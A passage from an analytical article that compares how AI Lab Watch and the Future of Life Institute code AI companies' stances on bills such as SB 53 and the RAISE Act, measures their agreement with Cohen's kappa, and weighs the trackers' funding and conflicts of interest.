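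Stein-Perlman records that Jack Clark, then Anthropic's policy head, criticised the RAISE Act, but the institute lists Anthropic's position on the bill as "N/A". The institute most likely missed Clark's remarks, since it counts executives' statements elsewhere, using Elon Musk's post on X as evidence of xAI's position on SB 1047 and Dario Amodei's newspaper article as evidence of Anthropic's position on preemption.

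Stein-Perlman classifies Anthropic as opposed to preemption. The institute also reports that opposition, but describes the company's endorsement of SB 53 as "deviating from its previous stance", because Anthropic wrote that frontier safety "is best addressed at the federal level". The difference in dates doesn't explain the discrepancy, since Anthropic endorsed the bill a week before Stein-Perlman last updated his site.

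The institute seems to have treated two questions as one, since Anthropic can want a federal law and still oppose blocking state laws before one exists. The institute's paragraph on SB 53 says that Anthropic "still prefers" a federal framework, and the word "still" is hard to reconcile with a shift in position. The entry was probably wrong when the institute wrote it, although Anthropic's October 2026 draft makes it look more accurate.

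### Associations and missing praise

The institute counts TechNet's opposition to SB 53 against Google, while Stein-Perlman has no entry for Google on that bill. On the RAISE Act, both trackers rely on associations' positions, but Stein-Perlman names each association and lists the companies it represents, so readers can decide how much of its position to attribute to each member. The institute makes that decision itself, and makes it differently for Google and Meta.

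The institute lists Meta as having "No public stance" on SB 53, which plainly omits the company's praise for the bill. Stein-Perlman quotes that praise, which Meta gave after the legislature's vote and weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

Summaries also need checking against the rows beneath them. Stein-Perlman opens by saying that companies other than Anthropic support preemption even without an adequate federal framework. But he goes on to report that Google wants preemption alongside a light federal framework, and he gives no details about xAI. The institute makes a similar mistake in 2026. One of its key findings is that public messaging at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverges from their "commercial conduct and legislative stance", but the only legislative stance it records for xAI is Musk's support for SB 1047. The finding about xAI may rest entirely on its commercial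 conduct.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

The July 2026 edition of the index adds a row for Illinois's audit bill, SB 315. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it. The institute lists the association's opposition under both Google and Meta in the same words, noting that each "is a member". This is fairer than how it treated the two companies on the RAISE Act.

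OpenAI's endorsement is dated only by year, so a coder can't tell whether OpenAI backed the bill while legislators were still voting or welcomed it afterwards.

The new entries on election money are the weakest part. In OpenAI's row, the institute lists Leading the Future because of Greg Brockman's role in it, and notes that the company says it does not fund super PACs directly. In Meta's row, it lists no election money, although Stein-Perlman had listed Meta's own committees the previous September. A reader would conclude that OpenAI, not Meta, was buying influence in elections. In Anthropic's row, the institute puts the $20 million gift to Public First Action next to that group's plan to back 30 to 50 candidates, without mentioning that the terms of the gift forbid spending it on elections.

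None of the older entries discussed above has changed, but one label had already changed for the worse. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute used the label "No publicly available information found", which described the result of a search. By December, it had replaced this with "No public stance" for xAI on preemption, which describes the company, and with "N/A" for Anthropic on the EU AI Act. As far as the entries show, no one had learned anything new about either company.

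The index stops at June 3, so quoting it in December as OpenAI's current position leaves out half a year. In August, OpenAI was asking California for more rules (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), and during the same half-year it warned against the Massachusetts reviews.

### Measuring agreement

Both trackers have a label in 17 of the table's 25 cells, and they agree in 13 of those, or 76 percent. This sounds good, but two people who both wrote "against" most of the time would often agree even if they assigned their labels at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

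κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Finding pₑ requires counting how the labels overlap, with "neutral", "mixed" and "no stance" treated as one category, "neither".

| AI Lab Watch's label | Institute: for | Institute: against | Institute: neither | Total |
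|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Against | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 3 | 17 |

If each tracker kept its own totals but scattered the labels at random, the chance that both wrote "for" in a given cell would be 6/17 × 6/17. Adding the same product for the other two categories gives

pₑ = (6×6 + 10×8 + 1×3) / 17² = 119/289 ≈ 0.41

κ = (0.765 − 0.412) / (1 − 0.412) = 0.60

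The trackers therefore achieved 60 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance. They also never assigned opposite positions, since every disagreement has "neither" on one side. Kappa doesn't reflect this, because it counts a disagreement between "for" and "neither" the same as one between "for" and "against".

Seventeen cells are too few to show much. The standard error is usually approximated as √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ), where n is the number of cells. Here it is about 0.17, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.26 to 0.94, or from poor to almost perfect agreement. With ten times as many cells in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.49 to 0.71.

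Even the wide interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the cells are independent. Google's and Meta's labels on the RAISE Act rest partly on the same trade associations, and the labels on the EU AI Act probably come from the same few press investigations. The trackers aren't independent of each other either, since the institute names AI Lab Watch as an inspiration and uses its list of safety research in another part of the index.

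Small coding choices also change kappa. If the institute had marked OpenAI as against SB 53, kappa would be 0.68. If "no stance" counts as missing data, kappa rises to 0.75, but the two cells dropped include the most important disagreement in the table. Preemption is awkward to code because backing it usually means opposing state safety rules. If a coder reverses the labels in that row so that "against" always means against regulation, the trackers still agree in the same cells. But "against" becomes more common, which raises chance agreement and lowers kappa to 0.52.

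Kappa also doesn't measure whether the trackers are correct, since two trackers that copied the same mistaken article would agree perfectly. For tables this small, a list of the cells where the trackers differ is more useful than kappa.

### The trackers' own interests

Stein-Perlman had no funder to please, but he has his own views on regulation. He thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act are too weak to matter much, although he defers to experts who rate them higher, and he suspects that companies are more hostile to regulation in private than in public. His opinions show mostly in his adjectives (he calls OpenAI's letter deceitful), which a reader can ignore and still use the labels. The larger weakness is that one person assigned the labels and nobody checked them.

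The institute campaigns on the questions it codes. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced spending of up to $8 million to rally support for AI rules. The institute also campaigns against preemption, which has its own heading in the indicator. It files the same kind of federal report as the companies, and congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* lists about $450,000 in lobbying through the law firm Dentons up to March 2026.

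Its funding is less of a worry. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says that the institute takes no money from large technology companies or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. Musk paid for its first grant programme soon after it was founded in 2014, but his company xAI gets an F overall, so the old tie has not helped it much. The institute names its largest donor, the programmer Vitalik Buterin, and says he has no role in its decisions. Another donor, Jaan Tallinn, sits on its board. He also led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which the page doesn't mention, and Anthropic has the index's top grade. Outside panellists set the grades, and nothing suggests that Tallinn influenced them, but a reader should know about the connection.

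The panel has a closer conflict of interest. Sneha Revanur, one of its seven members in 2026, founded and leads the advocacy group Encode. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the group was a sponsor of SB 53 under its earlier name, Encode Justice. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest. Not every panellist grades every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether she graded companies partly on their response to her group's bill.

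The campaign group's mistakes look more like the result of haste than of bias against the companies. Some make companies look worse than they are, such as the supposed shift on preemption and the missing praise from Meta. But leaving out OpenAI's position on SB 53, Clark's criticism and Meta's super PACs makes companies look better.

However, comparing these two trackers can't rule out a bias they share. Both are run by supporters of stricter regulation, who may make the same generous assumptions about what a safety bill would achieve. Comparing either tracker with a table by someone sceptical of regulation would be a harder test.

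### A short checklist

The same six checks work for any published classification.

| Check | AI Lab Watch, September 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A stated baseline for "support" and "oppose" | None | None |
| A link to the evidence for each label | Mostly, with more on a separate page | For newer entries; many older ones have lost the links they had in July 2025 |
| A date and bill version for each position | Versions for SB 1047 only | Usually just the year |
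| Silence kept apart from neutrality | Silent companies left out without comment | "N/A" and "No public stance" used without explanation |
| Results under other reasonable rules | None, apart from a note on SB 1047 | None |
| The coder's funding and policy aims | No funding; views stated openly | Funding published; campaigns on the same issues |
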